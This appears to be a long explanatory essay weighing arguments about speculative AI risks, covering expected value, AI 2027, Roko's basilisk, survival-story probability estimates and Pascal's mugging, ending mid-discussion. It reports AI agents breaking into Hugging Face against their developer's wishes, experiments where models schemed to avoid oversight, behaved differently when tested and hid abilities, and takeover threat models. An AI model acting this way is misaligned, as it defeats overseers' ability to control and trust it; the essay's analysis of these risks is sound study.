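# Arguments for Taking Speculative AI Risks Seriously

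## What is claimed when a speculative AI risk is said to deserve attention

Speculative AI risks are possible harms from artificial intelligence whose mechanism or probability nobody can yet establish from direct experience. The most discussed is that people could lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Others are presented as detailed stories with dates, and one, Roko's basilisk, is a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes those who did not help create it. People who raise these risks often ask others to take the risks seriously, but they do not always say what that would involve or what kind of reason they are giving.

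Worry about speculative AI risks is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that governments initiated, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The worry usually concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes this from artificial general intelligence, which would match the most competent people at most cognitive tasks, and suggests that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs. Such an AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023 many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that preventing human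 extinction by AI should have the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not include a probability or specify how much the world should spend on prevention.

People who argue about existential risk differ less over values than over how the world works. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast had said about AI, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. About 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about present facts and 11 per cent about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures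 to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and speakers often leave their values unstated. Still, an earlier project in which opposing experts argued with one another for months reached a similar conclusion, and it brought the two sides little closer together.

### Three sample claims

The broadest claim examined here is that people may lose control of advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Some experts think outcomes as bad as extinction are plausible. Others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that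 monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a somewhat wider definition that includes cases where people passively give up control and no AI system resists them.

*AI 2027* is far more specific. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. It tells a story, with dates, about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research during 2027 and reach superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the AI systems kill nearly everyone; in the other, a slowdown keeps them under human direction. *AI 2027* presents this story as a best guess, not a certainty. Readers often take away the stronger claim to be judged here, that events will follow this sequence on roughly these dates.

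Roko's basilisk comes from a July 2010 post on LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in rationality and AI. A user named Roko suggested that an otherwise benevolent superintelligence might punish people who foresaw it but did not work to bring it about, because the expectation of punishment would push them to help. The claim is that this threat is real and so gives people alive today a reason to act. The name refers to a mythical creature that kills anyone who meets its gaze, since on Roko's reasoning a person becomes a target by learning of the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's co-founder, rejected the argument, took down the post and banned the topic for five years.

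### What makes a risk speculative

Most risks that regulators and insurers handle are more familiar. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what follows from it, and they can use trials to find out how often the drug causes it at a given dose. But many of the harms that people fear from advanced AI have never occurred, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for cases where people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues think AI presents a harder problem because the list itself is incomplete.

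The lack of a precedent is one reason why nobody can calculate the probability. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might shift by a fifth or so depending on the data chosen. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that human extinction through AI has no comparable set of past cases. There is also no well-tested theory from which to derive a figure, since the mechanism would depend on future technology and the decisions of governments. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary enormously. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to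 12 per cent. Among forecasters with strong general records, the median was 0.38 per cent, and a quarter gave figures close to zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, yet the experts' upper quartile was at least a hundred times the forecasters' lower quartile.

A speculative risk may turn out to be likely, unlikely or impossible. A large asteroid impact in the coming century, by contrast, is very improbable but hardly speculative, because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can define a superintelligence that people cannot at present conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses, too, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. Their example shows that something hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable,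 but it does not raise the probability of superintelligence, since many other things that people once found hard to conceive of have never come about.

Evidence can also accumulate without yielding a probability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) therefore graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each test measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would carry over to real use. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious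 flaws. They reserve "speculative" for very weak or conflicting evidence, and gave that grade to autonomous replication, the ability of an AI to copy itself and keep the copies running, because the only two studies of it conflicted. Loss of control as a whole is still speculative in the wider sense of the word.

Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in large AI experiments, so their modest verdict carries some weight. The verdict is based on systems available up to mid-2025. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of that incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Loss of control therefore has partial precedents, but people were still able to investigate and respond,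 and an event from which they cannot recover has never happened. The evidence may also not become strong while the question is open, because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, responsible researchers cannot stage the most dangerous behaviour under realistic conditions.

### Expected value

The usual tool for weighing a harm that may not happen is expected value: the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and values v₁, v₂ and so on, it is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

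Suppose a house would cost $300,000 to rebuild and has a one in a thousand chance of burning down in a given year. An uninsured owner's expected loss is 0.001 × $300,000, or $300 a year. If a year's insurance costs $400, buying it leaves the owner $100 worse off on average. Most owners sensibly buy it anyway, because losing a home harms a person more than a thousand times as much as losing $300. The values in an expected-value calculation should therefore measure how good or bad each outcome is, which money does only roughly.

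The same multiplication explains why some people find existential risk so pressing. With eight billion people alive, a probability of 12 per cent, the upper quartile among AI experts in the tournament, gives 960 million expected deaths, and the forecasters' median of 0.38 per cent gives about 30 million. On either figure the danger looks like one of the largest in the world, and the totals are much higher if they include the generations that would never be born. Totals this large can make the disagreement over probability seem unimportant.

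That conclusion is premature. The insurer's one in a thousand comes from records of fires, while the 0.38 per cent is a judgement that nobody can check, and multiplying it by eight billion does not make it more reliable. Expected value also belongs to actions, and the size of a danger is not enough to work out what an action would achieve. A fire insurance contract specifies its payout, but nobody can guarantee the benefit of AI safety research or a ban. A research programme that lowered the chance of extinction from 0.38 to 0.37 per cent would save 800,000 lives in expectation, one that left the chance unchanged would save none, and one that inadvertently sped up the building of dangerous systems would increase expected deaths.

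### Four levels of attention

To ask for serious attention is to ask for one of four quite different responses, and they rise steeply in cost.

| Response | What it costs | What its advocates have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the claim | Hours or months of a few people's work | The claim is coherent, and nobody has already refuted it |
| Fund research on it | Money and talent that other problems could use | Research could reduce the uncertainty or the danger, and do so better than rival uses of the money |
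| Restrict technology because of it | Lost benefits, including for people who reject the claim | The danger is serious enough, the restriction would reduce it, and the reasons can persuade the public |
| Reorder one's life around it | Career, savings, relationships, peace of mind | This one person's effort would make enough difference to warrant the sacrifice |

Examining a speculative risk takes so little effort that the risk need not be likely to deserve it. Institutions nevertheless have rules that exclude such risks even from examination. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), the United Kingdom's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as those with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. The paper proposes a way to prepare without such estimates. Officials can imagine that an unreleased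 AI model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers, and ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need. They can answer these questions without agreeing on how likely the event is.

Research uses resources that could go to something else. Uuk and colleagues observe that a society trying to guard against every imaginable risk would exhaust its resources. They conclude that weak evidence of a catastrophic danger justifies gathering better evidence, but they advise regulators not to divert resources from better-established risks.

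Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of extinction from AI to justify restrictive public policy, such as a rule against releasing AI models openly for anyone to download and modify. They do not object to the forecasts as an academic activity, and they allow that companies may find them useful. But a government that restricts people in this way owes an explanation to those it harms, and in their view a forecaster's unexplained number is not an adequate one. A reader can accept this and still want research on extinction risk funded. The objection also does not rule out every restriction, because a government could justify one by observed incidents or the principle of caution instead of a forecast.

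The size of a danger does very little to show that someone should give up a career to work on it. Someone may be right that loss of control threatens everybody and still have no skill or position that bears on it, in which case leaving their career would be a great sacrifice that changed nothing. Roko's basilisk is unusual because it is directly an argument for this level of commitment. On Roko's account, the AI will punish precisely those people who examine the idea and then go on with ordinary life.

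### Three kinds of argument

People defend these responses with three kinds of argument, often together. One is the argument from probability, that a danger is likely and grave enough to outweigh the drawbacks of acting. Uuk and colleagues summarise a four-step version by the philosopher Leonard Dung. He argues that AI capable of disempowering humanity is feasible by 2100, that rivalry will lead somebody to build it, that the builders will fail to make it pursue the aims they intend, and that it will then seek power over people because power helps with almost any aim. An opponent has to reject at least one step, as do the optimists whom Koçak and colleagues studied. Some see no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and others hold that a designed system lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals.

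An argument from caution does not need a probability estimate. It usually rests on the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protection against a grave harm before anyone has proved the danger. Rendall and colleagues argue in this spirit that ignoring warnings about superintelligence is foolish even for someone who thinks they are probably unfounded. But an alien invasion would also be grave, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments do not worry much about one, so defenders of caution need some test of which dangers qualify. Uuk and colleagues use the quality and direction of the evidence. A regulator who follows them would still need evidence of a danger before acting, but not an estimate of its probability.

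An argument from effects concerns what happens when people believe or fear an idea, and it can succeed whether or not the idea is true. Yudkowsky's ban on discussing the basilisk is a clear example. He thought the basilisk argument failed, but Roko had reported that someone was having nightmares about it, and Yudkowsky also worried that a working version might exist. Such an argument can also favour spreading an idea, as when someone defends a frightening story by saying it draws people into safety research. Critics of the whole subject argue from effects too. Koçak and colleagues note that some advocates of responsible AI development regard talk of extinction as a diversion from misinformation and lost jobs. If it does divert attention from those problems, that is a drawback even if the danger of extinction is real.

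## Separate the particular scenario from the general danger

*AI 2027* could be wrong in almost every detail, and people could still lose control of advanced AI. A reader who finds the story of OpenBrain unconvincing has good reason to reject its dates and sequence of events. Whether the reader should also dismiss the risk of losing control depends on which part of the story is doubtful and how many other ways the same harm could happen.

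### How details affect probability

A scenario comes true only if every step in it happens. Its probability is therefore the product of the probabilities of the steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If a scenario has ten necessary steps and each has an 80 per cent chance, its probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Adding any detail that might be wrong lowers the probability, even though details make a scenario easier to picture.

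A general danger is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several scenarios would bring it about. If there are ten independent scenarios, each with a 2 per cent chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of the danger is about 18 per cent. A person can therefore consistently think that each scenario is very unlikely and that the danger is fairly likely.

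The 18 per cent figure depends on the routes being independent. If a single obstacle could block all ten, they might all succeed or all fail together, and the total could be as low as 2 per cent. Routes to an AI takeover share at least one requirement, an AI capable of carrying it out. Combining a long list of takeover scenarios as if they were independent will therefore give too high a figure.

Suppose someone puts the danger at 5 per cent, and one particular story accounts for half a percentage point of that. Proving that this story will not happen would lower the danger only to about 4.5 per cent. Doubt about a requirement that all the stories share has a much larger effect. A sound argument that no AI could ever outwit people would rule out *AI 2027* and every other takeover story. If the argument showed only that nobody can build superintelligence by the end of 2027, someone might still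 build it later.

The routes can also be very different. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts an open takeover by a superintelligence with a gradual accumulation of smaller harms. On the gradual route, AI weakens economies and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse of society. Finding the takeover absurd gives no reason to doubt the gradual route.

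Arguments, too, can be chains or sets of alternatives. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average, but how the premises are arranged matters more than how many there are. Yampolskiy's case that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently is a single chain. One of its premises is that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more. LeCun argues by three parallel routes that the dangers are manageable, so an opponent has to refute all three. Refuting any premise in Yampolskiy's chain would defeat his argument, but it would not show that people can control a superintelligence.

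### What survival would require

Most arguments about extinction describe how AI might destroy humanity, and sceptics reply that these descriptions are speculative. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) instead asks what would have to be true for humanity to survive, and finds that the answers are speculative too. It starts with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these is false. The paper describes four main ways this could happen, which it calls survival stories.

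Cappelen and colleagues use the name "technical plateau" for the story in which scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. Some critics of superintelligence doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep increasing. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the danger may not require superintelligence, since millions of AI systems of roughly human ability could be enough if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. A shortage of human-written training data might hold AI back for decades, but Cappelen and colleagues think it matters less over millennia.

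Humanity might also ban research that makes AI more powerful, an outcome called "cultural plateau". But governments do not agree that the danger is real, the technology is lucrative, and a country that stops alone would fall behind its rivals. A serious accident could change their minds, as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. However, cars kill more than a million people a year without provoking a ban, and no accident has yet led people to restrain a technology for a thousand years.

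Cappelen and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity. The systems would not have to be benevolent, since one that cared only about mathematics might leave people alone. But even that system would need computers and energy, and it might compete with people for them. Companies would also have little use for machines that ignored their customers, and would keep building others.

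The remaining possibility is oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any AI system that sets out to destroy them. But small risks accumulate. If oversight had a one in a thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. AI could itself help people monitor AI, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods in which new capabilities outpace the safeguards.

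AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ be the chances that they succeed, each on the assumption that those before it have failed. Then:

P(destruction) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

Cappelen and colleagues work through the result for people with different expectations:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
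|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment likeliest | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau likeliest | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Because the four differences multiply, the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 9⁴, or 6,561, times as high. Someone who gives each story a 5 to 25 per cent chance of success should put the chance of destruction between 32 and 81 per cent (the paper's lower figure, 24 per cent, is an arithmetic error). Changing one story's chance of failing changes the total in proportion. If the moderate optimist becomes 90 per cent confident of alignment, its chance of failing drops from 50 to 10 per cent,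 and the chance of destruction also drops by a factor of five, to 1.25 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the danger is significant, say at least 5 per cent. To put it below 5 per cent, someone who is 80 per cent sure that one of the two plateaus will hold must also be more than 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would work if both failed, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. This calculation shows how much confidence a low estimate requires. It does not show that the confidence is misplaced, which depends on how serious the difficulties with each story are.

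The calculation covers a few thousand years, and it defines destruction as either a drastic, lasting fall in population or a loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with forecasts of extinction by 2100, which cover a shorter period and a narrower outcome.

### Objections to the survival stories

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that alignment is as difficult as they suggest. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems to come into conflict with people because companies will build them to serve some people's interests against others'. Svarc replies that nation states also favour some people over others and are often in conflict, but this alone is not a good reason to expect them to wipe out humanity. Svarc thinks that anyone who predicts destruction should describe a mechanism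 that leads to it.

He makes a similar objection to the argument that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but that does not mean he should always pursue more of both. To establish the danger, one would have to show that AI systems with many different goals would do best by seeking power even if it meant destroying humanity, which is a much stronger claim.

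Cappelen and colleagues accept that neither consideration proves alignment will fail, and say they meant only that each makes success less likely. They also think the comparison with states is too reassuring. States deter one another because they are comparable in strength, and people might have no way to deter an AI far more powerful than themselves. A desire for power would also be more dangerous in AI systems if people kept replacing them and frustrating their goals.

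The two sides also disagree about the evidence from existing systems. Cappelen and colleagues had cited a list of almost a hundred alignment failures kept by the AI company DeepMind. Svarc replies that half of the entries are older than the training method they were supposed to discredit. In another example he examines, the model's only fault was asking an unnecessary question before working out a sum. Cappelen and colleagues respond by pointing to later experiments in which advanced models schemed to avoid oversight, behaved differently when they believed they were in a test, and hid their abilities. These experiments are much better evidence that training can leave a model with unwanted aims, but they still do not provide the mechanism Svarc asked for, by which such behaviour would lead to the destruction of humanity.

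Leonard Dung, who has himself argued that AI could disempower humanity, is more concerned that the list of survival stories is incomplete. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which those friendly to people restrain the rest. Leaving out a way to survive makes the estimated danger too high. The more usual method starts from ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so an omission there makes the estimate too low. Dung therefore recommends using both methods, one for an upper bound and the other for a lower bound.

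Cappelen and colleagues would add his example as a fifth story. If the moderate optimist gave it a 50 per cent chance, the danger would fall from 6.25 to about 3.1 per cent. They doubt that further omissions would make much difference, and compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has allowed for illness, a better invitation and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered the likely reasons for staying away. The analogy makes their method look more reliable than it is, because most people have seen many guests miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

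Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no reason to favour either outcome should arrive at a higher probability of destruction than first appears, because of how the layers of protection are related. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose each story has a 50 per cent chance of failing when considered alone, but whatever defeats one tends to weaken the next, so that each of the last three has a 70 per cent chance of failing once those before it have failed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.5 × 0.7³, or about 17 per cent, nearly three times the moderate optimist's figure. The formula allows for this only if the person using it estimates each story's chance of failing on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

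Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that unrest over rapid automation is a more promising route to a ban than an accident. Cappelen and colleagues reply that unrest over new machinery has generally delayed it but not stopped it for good, and that discontented workers in the United States have little influence on policy in China. They concede that a gradually growing danger may never trigger a precautionary rule in any single year.

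### Whether anyone could prove the danger unreal

Critics often complain that no observation could refute claims about existential risk from AI. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) divides AI risks into two levels. Level 1 contains risks he considers observable, such as lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He says claims about these risks meet the ordinary scientific standard of falsifiability, meaning that evidence could show them to be false. Level 2 contains superintelligence with hostile goals and AI that improves itself without limit, which he calls speculative because nobody has observed either. He wants governments to concentrate on Level 1.

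The complaint is fair for the broadest claim. If AI has not destroyed humanity by 2050, a believer can still say that it will later. But the broad claim depends on narrower ones, and El Louadi tests several of them himself. He argues that experiments in self-improvement level off after one or two cycles, and that every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025 came from people. If these findings count against the danger, as he thinks they do, evidence can bear on it.

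El Louadi adds that sixty years have passed since I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would set off runaway improvement, and that the lack of any such event should make people more sceptical. How much more sceptical depends on how likely a clear sign was by now if Good was right. Suppose someone gives Good's theory a 20 per cent chance, and thinks a clear sign had a 50 per cent chance of appearing by now if the theory is true. Without a sign, the probability of the theory falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11 per cent. If a sign had only a 5 per cent chance of appearing by now, the probability falls to just 19 per cent. For most of those sixty years computers were nowhere near human ability, so those decades are weak evidence against the theory.

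El Louadi's ranking helps regulators decide where they can act with confidence, because they can measure an existing harm and see whether a policy reduces it. But it does not compare how bad the harms would be, and it does not fully separate current harms from predicted ones. For instance, El Louadi lists 300 million jobs "at risk" as a current impact, although the loss of those jobs is a prediction.

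The evidence has also changed since he wrote in November 2025. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

The break-in showed that AI agents can act against their developer's intentions and do harm outside a test. The agents did something OpenAI did not want, and its barriers did not stop them, which is evidence against any confident version of the alignment or oversight story. To cause extinction, though, AI systems would need a way to kill or permanently subdue billions of people, and they would have to hold out against everyone who tried to stop them. The break-in involved neither, so it is not evidence that AI can cause extinction.

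### The record of failed predictions

People have been predicting that technology will destroy civilisation for about a century, and so far they have been wrong. Ben Landau-Taylor reviews the record in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). In the 1930s the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The Second World War killed around 7 per cent of Europe's population, about the same proportion as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. After 1945 people feared that nuclear weapons would make the planet radioactive, and later that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun. *The Population Bomb* (1968) led many people to expect mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned of exhausted resources and a poisoned environment.

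Landau-Taylor sees a common pattern in which scholars explain how some trend would be fatal if it went far enough. A few then vividly describe how this could happen within a decade or two, and journalists, activists and novelists repeat the scenario without the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years, most people lose interest. Careful authors who speak only of possible scenarios are, in his words, "never publicly proven wrong".

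This history is a good reason to distrust popular accounts of imminent doom, especially their dates. It is a weaker reason to think that a given danger is unreal. The fear that nuclear war would leave the world sunless, for example, is untested because no such war has happened. Some warnings may also have failed as predictions because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor himself describes how wealthy countries required industry to clean up its waste in the 1970s, and how manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. And no historian could record a correct prediction of human extinction, so people would find that every past prediction of it had failed, whether such predictions were usually foolish or usually just premature.

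Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown since the First World War, and says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, not by the record alone. He mainly asks believers to supply every step between a danger that is possible in principle and one that is close at hand. That is a reasonable test of a scenario that comes with a date. Someone who says only that people may lose control of AI at some point is making a weaker claim, and does not have to defend a date.

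### Why vivid threats attract worry

The most memorable stories are not necessarily the most likely. In *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) extend the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma from leaders to disasters. Their main example is Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. They accept that superintelligence is possible, but think that Skynet's appeal as a story makes it harder for people to judge how much to worry about it. They also draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry. If Skynet takes up too much of it, too little is left for climate change, which makes a duller story.

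Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, fear that a focus on extinction may likewise keep people from dealing with the harms AI does to society today. Whether it does depends on the kind of response. News about extinction can displace other stories from a newspaper's front page, and laws about it can displace others a government might pass that year, but a few dozen researchers studying loss of control hardly reduce the number of people working on climate change.

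A threat's charisma is also not enough by itself to show that people worry about it too much. That requires a separate estimate of how much worry the threat merits, since a film can be gripping about a real danger. Readers can reasonably discount whatever part of their concern comes from films, but this applies mainly to sudden takeovers by hostile machines. The slow erosion of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes has no villain like Skynet, so on Agar and Vilaça's reasoning it may receive less worry than it should.

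### Checking and pricing scenarios

A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true as written, but its details let people check it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a grading of the scenario in February 2026 and updated it in July. A grader compares each dated claim with what happened and, for quantities such as test scores, can also estimate the pace of events. If progress ran at two thirds of the scenario's speed, an event placed two years after publication would be due after about three.

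*AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely single year for the arrival of AI matching human abilities, with median estimates ranging from 2028 to 2032, according to a later clarification that Landau-Taylor quotes. Many readers had taken the title as a forecast that such an AI would arrive in 2027. But a year can be more likely than any other even when the event will probably come later. Landau-Taylor treats the clarification as an example of careful hedging. A median is still a definite commitment, and if 2032 passes without such an AI, the estimates will have been too early.

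The *AI 2027* grading is a self-assessment, although anyone can repeat it because the scenario is public. More importantly, the scenario places its decisive events in 2027, so a grading made in 2026 can test only the build-up. An accurate build-up would be a reason to trust the scenario on the speed of progress. It would be much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn on people, which depends on its goals and on the safeguards around it.

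Other scenarios describe events that may never happen, so graders could wait indefinitely. Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to use these too, which they call dark speculation. They model it on an American terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 the programme sent insurers a description of an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, including the street corner, time of day and wind direction. The insurers had to estimate what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Nothing like it had happened, but the description was detailed enough for them to look up which of their customers were in the affected area.

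For AI, one team would write scenarios in similar detail, and a separate team with experience in insurance would estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process as they learned more. If the second team judged that an event would happen once in 500 years on average and do $20 billion of damage, its expected cost would be $40 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want the teams to be independent, presumably because people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it too plausible. They also want the stories to include many causes and possible countermeasures, and they expect the pricing to curb both excessive pessimism and complacency.

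Their mathematical model sorts catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. Writing a scenario moves an event out of the first group, so people can begin to estimate it, though their estimates may still be poor. In the terrorism exercise, insurers were asked to estimate what a bomb would cost but not how likely it was, and likelihood is the harder question for AI. One kind of AI failure has now happened, in the Hugging Face break-in, and insurers can use it when they price similar attacks. They have nothing comparable for extinction, so any price would still rest on judgement.

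## Check whether the case rests on a tiny probability

The expected loss from human extinction is a probability that nobody can check multiplied by an enormous loss. If the loss is large enough, the result is large even when the probability is tiny. Critics therefore often compare work on AI risk to Pascal's wager or Pascal's mugging, in which a huge payoff seems to oblige a person to act on the slightest chance. The comparison damages the case for this work only if that case relies on a tiny probability.

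### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God even if they think God probably does not exist. If God exists, believers gain an eternity of happiness. If not, they lose only some time and a few pleasures. Let p be the probability that God exists and c the finite cost of a religious life. The expected value of believing is then:

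p × ∞ − (1 − p) × c = ∞

This holds for any p above zero, so it makes no difference whether p is a half or one in a trillion.

The writer Ozy Brennan gives the usual objection to the wager in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Many religions promise eternal happiness to their own followers, and there might be a god who punishes everyone who believes in gods. Every choice then has some chance of an infinite reward, so the calculation no longer favours Christianity. The wager also recommends a belief for its rewards, which are not evidence that the belief is true.

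Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging* replaces the infinite stakes of Pascal's Wager with finite ones. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you give him five dollars. In this notation, each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and a fourth arrow makes the number vastly larger still.

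The number is huge but takes only a few symbols to write. This is a problem for a common rule that gives an untested hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest full description is. A full description of the stranger's magic powers would be long, so his claim starts out very improbable. But one more arrow adds only one symbol to the description and enormously increases the number of victims, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI following this rule would let such threats override everything else, including the fate of the Earth. He said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, and he presented the case as an unsolved puzzle.

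The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the puzzle into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal gives him a one in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly answers that the larger promise is less believable, since the mugger probably does not have that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only then does the mugger make his final offer. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and in return he will get 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain in happy days is:

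10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99

Pascal hands over the wallet.

He loses it partly because he thinks 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit. He also settles on a probability before he hears how much is promised. If he had thought a promise of N days less likely than 1 in N, as he might have done with money, no offer would have been worth more than one day to him. But it is hard to justify a probability that falls so fast. One proposal is to treat it as extremely unlikely that any one person is in a position to affect so many others. But someone who followed that rule strictly would keep denying they were in such a position even when the evidence was overwhelming.

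In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer Bram Cohen observes that if such pleas worked, all the world's resources would go to con artists claiming to be aliens. He suggests telling the mugger that you have to keep the money for a real alien, and asking for evidence. This answer is consistent with maximising expected value, since money given to a fraud cannot go to someone with a genuine claim.

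### A mugger who cites research

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with claims about humanity's future. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. A brewery that also develops vaccines could stop it, but the brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy the stranger a pint. Pascal puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion and the chance that the pint would make the difference at one in a million, which gives a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Using academic work on existential risk, some of it by Bostrom, they calculate that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, which comes to ten quadrillion lives if each lasts a century. One pint therefore saves 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶, or ten, lives in expectation.

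Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out from some other cause first. If he puts the chance of that at 99 per cent, the pint still saves a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days to a life, that is 2,000 days (the mugger mistakenly says 200), so Pascal buys the pint.

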